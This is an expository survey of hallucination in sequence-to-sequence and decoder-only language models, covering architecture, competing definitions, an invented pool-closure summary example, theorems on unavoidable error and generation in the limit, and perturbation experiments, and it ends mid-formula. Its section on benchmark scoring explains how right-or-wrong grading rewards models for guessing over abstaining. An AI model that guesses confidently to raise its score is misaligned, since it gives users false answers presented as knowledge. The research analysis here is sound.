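# Hallucination in sequence-to-sequence language models: true, false and offensive novel output, and logical explanation as a remedy

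## Sequence-to-sequence models and what counts as hallucination

A sequence-to-sequence model is a neural network that turns one sequence, called the source, into another. It can turn a Chinese sentence into an English one, a news article into a summary, or a speech recording into a transcript. Engineers train these models on large collections of paired examples, and the output is usually fluent, but it sometimes includes content that is not in the source. A translation may mention a person who does not appear in the original sentence, and a transcript may contain whole sentences for a stretch of silence. Researchers call such additions hallucinations. Many are false and a few are offensive, but some are true and even useful, which is one reason the word has been so hard to define.

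### How an encoder-decoder model writes

In the classic sequence-to-sequence design, which dates from 2014, an encoder turns the source into numerical vectors and a decoder writes the output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The first versions compressed the whole source into a single fixed-length vector, which lost information from long inputs. Attention, introduced the same year, removed this bottleneck. At each step, the decoder computes weights for the encoder's vectors and takes their weighted sum, so different output tokens can draw on different parts of the source. Since 2017, most sequence-to-sequence models have been Transformers, which use attention throughout. *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds of attention in these models. Self-attention in the encoder relates source tokens to one another, self-attention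 in the decoder does the same for output tokens, and cross-attention connects the output to the source.

Write x for the source and y₁, y₂, … for the output tokens. The model gives the whole output the probability

p(y | x) = ∏ₜ p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x)

which is the probability of the first token given the source, times that of the second token given the source and the first token, and so on. An output of three tokens with probabilities 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8 has a probability of 0.432. Every factor depends on two things, the source and the words already written, and nothing in the formula fixes how much each of them counts. Anyone who has heard the first half of a stock phrase can supply the rest, and a decoder with enough practice in English can do something similar while the source contributes next to nothing. Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, has this problem. According to *Reducing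 Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), its decoder can give high probability to fluent text even where the recording contains little or no speech. Whisper does estimate whether anyone is speaking, but the same decoder makes that estimate.

Training adjusts the model to give high probability to reference outputs, which are usually written by people. The standard loss is the sum of −log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x) over all positions, where the y's are the reference tokens. The model therefore predicts each token from the correct preceding tokens, even where it would have generated different ones, which is called teacher forcing. In use there is no reference, so the model has to continue from its own output, including any mistakes. This mismatch between training and use is called exposure bias, and some researchers suspect it is a cause of hallucination.

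The loss also rewards the model for matching each token of the reference, whether or not the source supports it. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) point out in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* that a text can be inconsistent with its source and still have a fairly high likelihood. If the journalist who wrote a reference summary added a fact that the article lacks, the loss rewards the model for adding it too.

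A trained model produces probabilities, and a decoding method turns them into text. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, but it can miss the most probable output overall. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and the best continuation has probability 0.5 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding starts with A and produces an output with probability 0.30, while the best output starting with B has probability 0.36. Beam search keeps several of the best partial outputs at each step, and a beam of two would find the better output here. *Low-Burden Data Augmentation for Dysarthric ASR via Zero-Shot Voice Cloning* (2026), for example, used Whisper with a beam of ten and prohibited repeating any run of three tokens.

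The third common method is sampling, which draws each token at random in proportion to its probability. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The program divides the model's raw scores by the temperature before converting them into probabilities, so a low temperature concentrates the probability on the most likely tokens. In a 2015 blog post on an older type of network, the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy trained a small model, with about 3.5 million parameters, on the essays of the investor Paul Graham. Lower temperatures gave more conservative text, and higher ones gave more variety and more mistakes. At a temperature near zero, the model repeated one phrase about startups endlessly. None of these methods checks the text against anything outside the model's own probabilities.

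### What pre-training adds, and where encoder-decoders survive

Developers now almost always pre-train a text model on a large amount of ordinary text before training it on paired examples. Two well-known encoder-decoder models, Google's T5 and Facebook's BART, learn to restore passages after parts have been hidden or scrambled. GPT-type models, which are decoder-only, treat the prompt and output as one text and learn to predict each token from all the tokens before it.

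The two designs are closer than they look. In prefix language modelling, a training method that Zhang and colleagues used for their encoder-decoder models, the first part of a text counts as given and the model predicts only the rest:

p(xₖ … xₙ | x₁ … xₖ₋₁) = ∏ p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁), for t from k to n

If the given part is treated as the source, this is the same as the encoder-decoder formula. A chat model that summarises an article therefore performs the same kind of prediction task as a dedicated summariser. It has no separate cross-attention mechanism, however, because the source and output pass through the same self-attention (*Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation*, 2026). Findings about hallucination that depend only on the formula should apply to both designs, but findings about cross-attention may not.

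Pre-training matters for hallucination mainly because it gives the model knowledge that isn't in the source text. In an example from Maynez and colleagues, a BBC article described how Zac Goldsmith won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London, but didn't mention the year of the election. A fine-tuned GPT model correctly added "2016" to its summary, as did the human who wrote the reference summary. Through the same process that produced this useful background, the model also changed the candidate's name to "Zac Goldwin" in the same sentence, though there is no Conservative MP of that name.

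Most large language models today are decoder-only, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the success of the GPT models rather than to evidence that the older encoder-decoder design is worse. They trained both kinds of model at sizes from about 150 million to about 8 billion parameters. The decoder-only models used computing power more efficiently in pre-training, but after instruction tuning the encoder-decoder models performed about as well and needed less computing power to run.

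In 2026 encoder-decoders are most established in speech recognition. *Lossless Inference Acceleration for ASR via EAGLE-Style Speculative Decoding* (2026) calls Whisper "a widely adopted backbone" for research; the version it uses has 32 encoder layers, 32 decoder layers and about 1.55 billion parameters. *Domain-Adaptive ASR for Telephony AI Agents* (2026) fine-tunes NVIDIA's Canary models, also encoder-decoders, for contact centres. For translation, Meta's *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which covers 1,600 languages, starts from a decoder-only language model and either fine-tunes it as it is or builds an encoder-decoder from it. In 2025 Google announced *T5Gemma*, a set of general-purpose encoder-decoders converted from decoder-only models, saying that the design often excels at summarisation and translation but had received little attention. Google reported that the successor, *T5Gemma 2*, generally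 performed better after further training than its decoder-only counterparts.

### How the word changed its meaning

In psychiatry, a hallucination is a vivid perception without an external stimulus. Computer vision researchers borrowed the word early and gave it a positive meaning. According to *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022), it referred to techniques that deliberately added detail, such as sharpening a low-resolution image or filling in a missing part. Karpathy's 2015 post used the word in a sense closer to the present one. Another of his networks, trained on raw Wikipedia text, produced a link to a Yahoo address that does not exist, and Karpathy remarked that "the model just hallucinated it".

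Translation research made the word a technical term. In *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (2018), Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues applied it to translations "completely untethered from the source material", which they could provoke by perturbing the input. Later papers usually cite this work under the name of Katherine Lee, a co-author. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (2021), Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt studied two prominent types. A detached hallucination is fluent but unrelated to the source, and an oscillatory one keeps repeating the same phrases. In this sense, the term covers severe failures but not a single mistranslated word.

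Maynez and colleagues set a lower threshold for summarisation, where a summary hallucinates if it contains any span that the document does not support. They separated intrinsic hallucinations, which misrepresent the document's content, from extrinsic ones, which add content that the reader cannot infer from it. In summaries of the Goldsmith article, "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan" is intrinsic, because the article mentions both Khan and the office of mayor but does not confirm that Khan had held it. Another system's "Nigel Goldsmith" is extrinsic, because the name Nigel does not appear in the article. A correct addition, such as "2016", is a factual hallucination.

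Ji and colleagues kept the two terms but defined them slightly differently. In their survey, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, while the source neither supports nor contradicts an extrinsic one. If the article merely fails to confirm that Khan was once mayor, the phrase about him contradicts nothing, so under the survey's definitions it is extrinsic rather than intrinsic. Counts of "intrinsic" errors from two studies may therefore not be comparable.

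After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, newspapers began to use "hallucination" for any confident falsehood from a chatbot, and in 2023 the Cambridge Dictionary added the new sense. Much research now uses the word similarly. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) adopts the definition "plausible yet nonfactual content", which does not refer to a source text. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, use a broader definition that includes content that is incorrect, contradictory or without a reliable basis. Some writers would prefer to drop the word. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reports the philosophical objection that a language model does not misperceive anything, because it is indifferent to truth. That objection to the metaphor seems fair, but it does not settle which outputs count as errors.

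### Support and truth as rival standards

Some researchers define a hallucination as content that the source does not support, and others as content that is not true of the world. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the conflict with a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, a model answers that he is a fictional character with no real address. A summarisation researcher may call that answer a hallucination because it conflicts with the passage, while a researcher in general question answering may call it correct.

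How much the difference matters depends on the task. Ji and colleagues found very little tolerance for unsupported content in summarisation, and more in open-ended conversation, where a system should also be engaging. Even within summarisation, Maynez and colleagues saw no consensus on adding true information that is absent from the source. They accept such additions when they improve the summary, much as a good sports report reflects an understanding of the game. Ji and colleagues grant that true additions can be informative, but note that most researchers treat them with caution because they can't be verified against the source.

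Kees van Deemter (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination*, criticised the logic of existing definitions. He used a simple example in which a program has to put into words that a restaurant serves Italian food and that its prices are low. Under a definition by Ondřej Dušek and Zdeněk Kasner, there is hallucination when the output does not follow from the input, and omission when the input does not follow from the output. The outputs "x is a veggie restaurant" and "x is an affordable Norwegian restaurant" therefore both count as hallucination and omission, although only the Norwegian one contradicts the input. The definition in Ji and colleagues' survey separates these two, but it groups "x is a veggie restaurant", which leaves out both the Italian food and the low prices, with "x is an affordable veggie Italian restaurant", which keeps both and adds one detail. Each definition groups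 together errors that could do quite different damage.

Van Deemter's remedy is to ask about "follows from" in both directions:

- If each follows from the other, input and output match.
- If only the output follows from the input, the output is too weak: "x is an Italian restaurant".
- If only the input follows from the output, the output is too strong: "x is an affordable veggie Italian restaurant".
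- If neither follows, the two are either independent ("x is a veggie restaurant") or contradictory ("x is an affordable Norwegian restaurant").

He acknowledges the scheme's limits. Classical logic ignores topic, so "The cat is on the mat" falls into the same class as the veggie restaurant. If read literally, a weather report of "wall-to-wall sunshine" would count as a hallucination about walls. Vague words are also a problem, since it is unclear whether a temperature above 22 degrees means the day is warm. The scheme applies in full only when the output should express everything in the input. Only half of the test applies to a summary, because a summary should leave things out. An essay or an answer to an open question has no input in the required sense.

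A further difficulty is how much background knowledge "follows from" may draw on. "Italian" and "Norwegian" exclude each other only if a restaurant has just one cuisine, and the input does not state that rule. More follows from the input if more background knowledge is allowed. For example, "2016" follows from the Goldsmith article if the reader also has a list of British elections. Van Deemter met this problem in a pilot study on commercial advertisements, where a reader could often infer the added information with high probability. He and his colleagues encouraged annotators to overlook phrases like "This place has an amazing atmosphere", because a dissatisfied customer could hardly prove them false in court. He acknowledges that this replaces the question of whether the output follows from the input with the question of whether it is true.

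Liu and colleagues, who first put forward their unified definition in December 2025, try to end the dispute by making the standard a parameter. Anyone who measures hallucination must first specify

- a reference world W, meaning whatever counts as true for the task, for example a source article, a database or the state of a chess game;
- a view V, the part of that world that is relevant to the input and that the model can see;
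- a conflict policy P, which settles what prevails when two sources of information disagree.

A truth function then labels each claim in the output "true", "false" or "unknown", and the output counts as a hallucination if at least one claim is false. The model's answer is a hallucination if the reference world is the passage about Holmes, but not if it is the real world. The definition also excludes planning mistakes, such as when a program understands a web page correctly but chooses a poor action. The definition is useful because it explains how a system can improve on one benchmark and get worse on another when the two use different reference worlds. Liu and colleagues admit that the definition doesn't settle how to divide a text into claims, what to use as W when the question could be about anything, or whom to believe when authorities disagree.

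Their larger aim, to absorb all earlier definitions, is harder to accept. They do not count claims with the value "unknown" as hallucinations, but Ji and colleagues define an extrinsic hallucination as a claim that the source leaves unknown. If W is the source article, the new definition therefore excludes every extrinsic addition, true or false. An evaluator could include these additions by treating whatever the article omits as false, which would make "2016" false. Or the evaluator could expand W to include the real world, in which case "2016" would not be a hallucination. The evaluator still has to decide how to treat true additions, and the new notation does not make that decision easier.

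### Five summaries of one news item

An invented example helps to keep the issues apart. The news item has three sentences:

> Harrowfield town council voted on Tuesday to close the swimming pool on Canal Street. An engineer's report put the cost of repairs at £2 million. Councillor Dana Whitfield, who voted against the closure, said that local children would have nowhere to learn to swim.

Suppose the item is accurate but doesn't mention that the pool opened in 1974. Five systems each write a one-sentence summary of it.

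| Summary | Does the item support it? | Is it true? | Is it offensive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. The council has voted to close the Canal Street pool, which needs £2 million of repairs. | Yes | Yes | No |
| B. The council has voted to close the Canal Street pool, which opened in 1974. | Not the date | Yes | No |
| C. The council has voted to close the Canal Street pool, which opened in 1991. | Not the date | No | No |
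| D. The council has voted to keep the Canal Street pool open. | No, the item contradicts it | No | No |
| E. The idiots on the council have voted to close the Canal Street pool. | Not the insult | The vote, yes; the insult is hardly a factual claim | Yes |

In the usual terminology, B contains a factual extrinsic hallucination, C a non-factual extrinsic one and D an intrinsic one. E contains added toxicity, an offensive term in the output with no offensive counterpart in the source. Under the unified definition, what counts as a hallucination depends on the reference world. If the reference world is the news item, only D contains a hallucination, because the item leaves both dates unknown. If it is the real world, C contains one too.

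The three columns can also combine in ways the table does not show. If the newspaper had got the repair bill wrong, summary A would be false even though the item supports it. If the newspaper had misreported the vote, D would be true even though it contradicts its source. If the item had quoted Whitfield calling her colleagues idiots, a summary that quoted her would be offensive but accurate and fully supported. Offensiveness therefore needs its own measure. Meta, for example, included a separate toxicity classifier among the evaluation tools of *Omnilingual MT*.

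Sentences B and C have the same form, and their dates stand in the same logical relation to the item, so comparing the summary with the source cannot show that B is useful and C is false. A filter that deletes everything unsupported removes both. Keeping B and dropping C requires information from outside the summary and the source.

One proposal is to require a system to give a logical explanation of its output before anyone trusts it. The explanation would state the premises on which a claim rests and the steps that lead from them to the claim. For the date in summary B, the system would have to give a premise from outside the news item that a reader could look up, such as an entry in the town's records.

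## What mathematical theory says about unavoidable error

Summary C in the example above gave the wrong year for the opening of the Canal Street pool. No rule connects a pool with its opening date, so a model whose training data lacked the date can only guess it or leave it out. Since 2024, several research groups have proved theorems about how often such guesses must be wrong. The theorems rest on conditions that a deployed system need not meet, although some of the papers' titles suggest that false output is unavoidable.

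### Facts that appear only once

Predicting text well and stating only truths are different goals. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) gives the example of a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. People write such sentences, so a phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is predicting well. But a program that freely generated sentences of this kind would produce mostly falsehoods, because most combinations of person, food, restaurant and day don't match a meal that anyone ate.

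Kalai and Vempala's theorem concerns arbitrary facts, such as a person's birthday or what someone ate on Tuesday, which nobody could work out from the rest of the training data. Systematic facts follow from a rule, as with 17 being less than 252,395, and they see no statistical reason for a model to get these wrong.

The theorem also assumes that the model is calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala apply this idea to whole statements. The statements that a calibrated model produces with probability z should each make up, on average, a share z of the statements in ordinary text. They did not use single words because older models that predicted each word from the previous two were calibrated word by word and still produced mostly gibberish.

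A method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953 estimates how much probability a calibrated model should give to statements it has never seen. When a reader has seen n statements, the chance that the next one will be new is called the missing mass. The Good-Turing estimate of it is the number of statements that occurred exactly once, divided by n. This works because a statement picked at random from the n would have been new to a reader of the others exactly when it occurs only once in the collection. The share of statements that occur only once therefore indicates how often one more statement will be new.

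From there it is a short step to falsehood. A calibrated model gives unseen statements, taken together, about as much probability as ordinary text does. It cannot tell which of them are true, and the false ones far outnumber the true ones, so nearly all of that probability falls on falsehoods. In the simplest version of the theorem, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

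Suppose the training data mention birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those mentions are for people whose birthday appears only once. Then about 20% (200/1,000) of the birthdays that a calibrated model produces should be false. The denominator is the number of mentions, not the number of people. If the data covered 1,000 people, with 200 birthdays mentioned once and the other 800 mentioned ten times each, there would be 8,200 mentions and the estimate would fall to 2.4%.

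With so little data, the 20% is only an estimate, and the theorem does not guarantee it. For n = 1,000, the last term alone is 0.22. Birthdays also have only 364 wrong dates for each right one, which makes the third term 0.82. Kalai and Vempala had in mind facts like what someone ate for lunch, which have far more possible falsehoods.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved a version that suits birthdays better. It covers models that respond to prompts, and it allows some of the answers in the training data to be "I don't know". Let s be the share of the N training examples whose question gets an answer exactly once in the data, m the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and δ a measure of miscalibration. Then, again with a probability of at least 99%,

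error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

If a perfectly calibrated model is trained on a hundred million examples, with 364 possible wrong dates per person and a share s of facts seen once equal to 20%, its error rate is at least 18.0%. By the same theorem, some calibrated model has an error rate of at most 20.1% in this case, so s is close to the best possible lower bound on the error rate.

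The predicted rate of hallucination depends on the kind of fact. If half of all posts about people's lunches report facts that appear only once in the training data, about half of a calibrated model's statements about lunches should be false. The capitals of countries appear so often that the bound is uninformative, and models rarely get them wrong. Books and articles are also mentioned in many places, by their authors and publishers, so the theorem gives little reason to expect invented references, yet these have been among the most notorious hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala suspect that models lack the capacity to store so many titles. If so, a database of titles would help, even one built only from the training data.

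### Writing a valid statement and recognising one

Kalai and colleagues also proved a more general inequality, which compares generating valid statements with recognising them. It divides all plausible outputs into a set V of valid ones, which may include "I don't know", and a set E of errors. Imagine a test in which half of the items are valid outputs, drawn with the same probabilities as the training data, and half are errors picked uniformly at random. Any language model can take this test without further training. It counts an output as valid if it gives that output a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Write err_iiv for the share of items it misclassifies ("iiv" stands for "is it valid") and err for the probability that it generates an error. Then

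err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ is the difference between the total probabilities that the model and the training distribution give to outputs above the threshold. The proof assumes that the set of plausible outputs is finite and that the training distribution contains no errors. Real training data do contain errors, which should make the model err more. The inequality holds for every model, but it is informative only if errors far outnumber valid outputs and δ is small.

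The proof considers the two ways of failing the test, accepting an error and rejecting a valid output. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates each accepted error with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much. The rejected outputs are those below the threshold. Their total probability in the training text is twice the share of the test made up of wrongly rejected valid outputs, and the model gives them the same total to within δ. At most |V| of them are valid, each with a model probability of at most 1/|E|, so valid outputs account for at most |V|/|E| of the model's total and the rest is errors.

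For a single birthday, one date is valid and 364 are errors. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, which is just below the threshold of 1/364, so it rejects every date and gets the valid half of the test wrong. This makes err_iiv = 1/2. With δ = 0, the bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, almost exactly the model's actual error rate of 364/365. A model that always answers "I don't know", although the training text always gives the date, never makes an error, but its δ is 1 and the bound falls below zero. Such a model is consistent with the inequality, which shows only that it predicts the training text badly.

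Pre-training tends to make δ small because, whenever δ is not zero, the model could lower its loss by scaling the probabilities of all outputs above the threshold up or down. If a model is flexible enough to make this adjustment, δ is zero at a minimum of the loss. Consistent with this, OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pre-training and less so after reinforcement learning.

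A model can also fail the test because it is a poor model. Kalai and colleagues use the prompts "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". A model that uses only the last two words can't choose correctly between "her mind" and "his mind", so at least half of its completions are wrong, however much text it was trained on. A better model removes this kind of error, and sometimes working through the steps is enough. DeepSeek-V3 could not count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, spelled the word out and got it right. An explanation can establish a systematic fact like this by deriving it, but an arbitrary fact such as a birthday can't be derived, so its explanation has to point to a record.

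### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

After pre-training, developers train models further, partly to reduce false statements. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks hinder this effort. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". Since a guess can be right, guessing always has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave little.

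They propose to state a confidence threshold t in each question and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, while "I don't know" scores zero. An answer that is correct with probability p then has the expected score

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. For a model that is 60% sure of its answer, the rules compare as follows.

| Scoring rule | Penalty for an error | Expected score of the 60% guess | Better choice |
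|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong (t = 0) | 0 | 0.60 | Guess |
| t = 0.5 | 1 | 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 | Guess |
| t = 0.75 | 3 | 0.60 − 1.20 = −0.60 | Abstain |
| t = 0.9 | 9 | 0.60 − 3.60 = −3.00 | Abstain |

(The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but its own formula gives 3.)

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), using SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, and four leading models of 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. As a simple safeguard, each model answered every question twice and abstained if it judged that its two answers disagreed. This reduced errors but also lowered the accuracy of all four models, with Grok 4's falling from 49% to 36%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard. When the questions stated a penalty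 equivalent to one point per error, the safeguard raised all four models' scores. With penalties of three and nine points, every model scored below zero without the safeguard, so it would have scored higher by answering nothing.

The proof establishes which behaviour earns the most points. It doesn't show how much of the false output of current models comes from training towards such scores. The experiment doesn't show this either, because it changed the prompts and the scoring but did not retrain any model. Kalai and colleagues also concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question.

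### Learning to generate from examples alone

In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) ask whether a program can learn to produce new valid strings from valid examples alone. They make no assumptions about probability or calibration. A "language" here is any infinite set of strings, such as all grammatical sentences. It has to be infinite because the program must produce new strings forever.

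They describe the problem as a game between an adversary and a generator, who both know a list of candidate languages, which may be infinitely long. The adversary secretly picks one of them, K, and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, as long as every string eventually appears. At each step, the generator outputs a string that the adversary has not yet revealed, and nobody tells it whether the string belongs to K. The generator succeeds "in the limit" if, after some finite step, every string it outputs belongs to K.

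Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a single algorithm succeeds for every such list. This was a surprise, because Mark Gold and Dana Angluin had shown decades earlier that the seemingly similar task of identifying K is impossible for most lists. An example adapted from Kleinberg and Mullainathan's paper shows the difference. Let the candidates be the set of all integers and, for every integer a, the set of integers from a upwards. The adversary has revealed −3, 0 and 5. If K is the set of all integers, the generator can never confirm this, because the examples so far always fit a set that starts at the lowest of them. But it can avoid errors by always naming a new number above the lowest example, such as 6, because that number belongs to every candidate that fits.

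*On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) outlines the general algorithm, which works in a similar way. At step n, it discards every candidate language that lacks any of the examples seen so far. From the rest, it selects a sequence in which each language is a subset of the one before. It then outputs a new string from the last language in the sequence that is among the first n on the list. From some step onwards, K is in the sequence and every language after it is a subset of K, so the output is valid. However, the algorithm may draw its output from an ever smaller part of K. In the game with integers, a generator that only names numbers above the lowest example will never name a lower one, even if every integer is valid.

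### The trade-off between breadth and validity

Kleinberg and Mullainathan left open whether a better generator could avoid this loss of breadth. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) showed that for most lists it can't, if breadth means eventually being able to produce every unseen string of K.

The game with integers again shows why. Suppose a generator achieves both validity and breadth. The adversary reveals −3 and then only higher numbers until the range of the generator's possible outputs settles on the integers from −3 upwards, as it must, because those may be the whole language. The adversary then reveals −4, waits until the range settles again, does the same with −5, and so on. If this continues forever, the adversary lists all the integers, but the generator excludes valid numbers every time its range settles, so it does not achieve breadth.

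Kalavasis and colleagues proved this for every list on which identification is impossible, and for random examples as well as adversarial ones. Their theorem covers any generator that writes one token at a time and does a finite amount of computation for each, including models that call other programs. Weakening the requirement to let the generator miss finitely many strings helps little, because a generator whose range eventually stops changing still cannot meet it. If breadth isn't required, however, the probability of failure falls exponentially with the number of examples.

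The trade-off disappears if the generator also sees invalid strings labelled as such. In the game with integers, learning that −4 is not in the language would be enough to identify the set that starts at −3. Kalavasis and colleagues proved that negative examples make both validity and breadth possible for every countable list, meaning one whose entries can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. They regard this as theoretical support for human feedback after pre-training, which trains a model in what not to write.

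### Refinements from 2026

Full breadth is a strict standard, and later papers treat breadth as a matter of degree. One measure ranks the strings of K, for example by importance, and takes the share of the first n strings that the generator eventually produces, as n grows. In *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, Kleinberg and Wei (2026) recount their earlier proof that one generator can guarantee a share of one half for every countable list and still eventually stop making errors. One half is the maximum only because the adversary can reveal every other string first, so requiring validity does not reduce breadth on this measure.

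A generator with high overall coverage can still neglect a topic or style, so Kleinberg and Wei's new paper requires coverage in every sufficiently large region. If the strings lie along a line, they give an exact formula for the best local coverage that a generator can guarantee for each language. A single generator attains the best value for every language at once, but that value can be anything from zero to one half, depending on the list of candidate languages. In two or more dimensions, there may be no single best generator, because one that is optimal for a certain language may have to perform worse on another. Kleinberg and Wei determine exactly which combinations of guarantees are possible, after excluding regions that contain too few strings for their size. Every generator in these theorems eventually stops making errors, so the proven limits apply to coverage.

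Ganju, McVoy and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation*, count a string towards breadth only if the generator produces it by a deadline that depends on the string's rank. They construct a list of languages on which every generator that eventually stops making errors has zero timely coverage in the worst case, whatever the deadlines. If errors may continue at a rate that shrinks towards zero, a randomised generator can achieve the optimal coverage of one half, provided the deadlines grow faster than linearly with rank. This is impossible when the deadlines are proportional to rank.

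The error rate also must not fall too quickly. If the generator must produce the string of rank i by step i², its error rate at step t has to shrink more slowly than 1/√t. Of the results in these papers, this comes closest to showing that useful output requires some invalid output, but it concerns a generator that must cover an unknown infinite language on schedule while an adversary chooses the order of the examples.

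Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, study generators that never stop making errors but limit their long-run share of steps to some rate β. They proved that

- for every β above 0 and up to 1, there is a collection of languages that a generator can handle with error rate β but not with any lower rate;
- for some collections, a generator succeeds only if it makes infinitely many errors, although their share of the steps can tend to zero;
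- for at least one collection, the adversary can prevent any given generator from ever producing a single correct string.

They found a similar hierarchy for combinations of error rate and breadth, and for generators that may not repeat themselves. These hierarchies apply only to uncountable collections of languages, which are too large to number 1, 2, 3 and so on. For countable collections, Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm reduces the errors to a finite number. There are only countably many computer programs, so any collection of languages that programs can define is countable. The hierarchies therefore give no reason to expect a minimum error rate in a real system.

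### How far the theorems reach

Ganju and colleagues criticise the early results on breadth for implying that a generator must shrink to a tiny part of the language, a prediction they call "increasingly out of step with empirical reality". The objection seems right, though it is more a problem with the strict definition of breadth than with the proofs. The results also assume an endless list of candidates. If the list is finite, identification in the limit is always possible, and the trade-off between validity and breadth disappears. The positive results are no more practical, since a generator that stops making errors "in the limit" may first need more examples than anyone will ever collect.

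The statistical bounds of Kalai and his colleagues are closer to practice, and they depend on calibration. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have had no training after pre-training, although some writers have concluded that it is inevitable in general. Their counterexample is a system that uses a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and answers "I don't know" to everything else. It produces no falsehoods, but it is badly calibrated as a model of ordinary text. OpenAI's web page about the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, likewise notes that models "can abstain when uncertain". A system that abstains as often as the counterexample may be much less useful than a chat model, and the theorems do not determine how much useful output would survive.

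The bounds also assume that the facts are arbitrary and that the model relies only on its training, so they don't apply when it can look a birthday up in a register. If the search finds nothing, the model must again either guess or abstain, and right-or-wrong scoring still favours guessing. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that their idealised setting, with at most one fact per document, may overstate the real-world minimum error rate.

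The theory is more encouraging for models that work from a source. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical argument that a translation or summary must contain unsupported content, because a program that can check the output against the source can discard the failures. In the classification bound, if "valid" means "supported by the source", the model has the information it needs to recognise valid output, so err_iiv can be close to zero.

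The dates in summaries B and C are a different case because their truth depends on something outside the source. Suppose journalists add the opening date to one in ten articles about a closing pool. A calibrated model will add dates about as often, even for pools whose opening dates were not in its training data, and most of the dates it adds for those pools will be wrong. To keep summary B and avoid summary C, a system has to either look up the dates it has not learned or depart from calibration by leaving them out.

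None of these results depends on the network's design, so they apply to both encoder-decoder and decoder-only models. They do not apply to offensiveness, because an insult can be valid under either theory's definition.

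## Training experiments that produce or reduce hallucination

The theorems treat a model as a probability distribution over outputs, so they can't show which data or training method makes a particular model hallucinate. Researchers test this by training several versions of a model that differ in one respect, such as the share of mismatched pairs in the data, and comparing their outputs. Most of these models are small, and researchers often add far more of the suspected cause than ordinary training data contain. The experiments can therefore show that a factor causes hallucination, but not how much of a large commercial system's hallucination it causes.

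### Breaking a translation with one extra token

In a 2018 study, Agarwal and colleagues produced hallucinations by inserting a single token into the source sentence and translating it again. The web page *Hallucination*, which summarises the study, describes the procedure for a German-English recurrent model, a type that preceded the Transformer. The researchers first discarded sentences that the model already translated badly. They then inserted a common word, a rare word or a punctuation mark at the beginning, near the end or somewhere in the middle of each remaining sentence. They counted the new translation as a hallucination if it shared almost no words with the old one.

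Insertions broke the translations of 73% of the sentences with greedy decoding and 48% with beam search. A very small Transformer did better, at about 15%. The procedure tried many insertions per sentence, so these figures are the share of sentences that at least one insertion broke, and the risk from any single typo is lower.

The most effective remedy was to add a perturbed copy of every training sentence to the data. This helped mainly against perturbations with the same kinds of token and positions as those in the added copies, so the model had learned to ignore particular perturbations rather than perturbations in general. *Reducing Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation with Feature Attribution* (2022) reports a similar weakness in a Romanian-English model. An unknown-word token seriously damaged the translation, especially early in the sentence, while a common Romanian word in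 the same place did less damage.

### Memorised sentences

Agarwal and colleagues did not explain why some sentences break and others don't. Raunak and colleagues suspected that the fragile ones were those the model had memorised. To measure memorisation, they trained ten small Transformers, each on a different random selection of about 101,000 out of 160,000 German-English sentence pairs. Most pairs were therefore in the training data of some models but not of others, and the memorisation value of a pair is

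average score of the models that trained on it − average score of the models that did not

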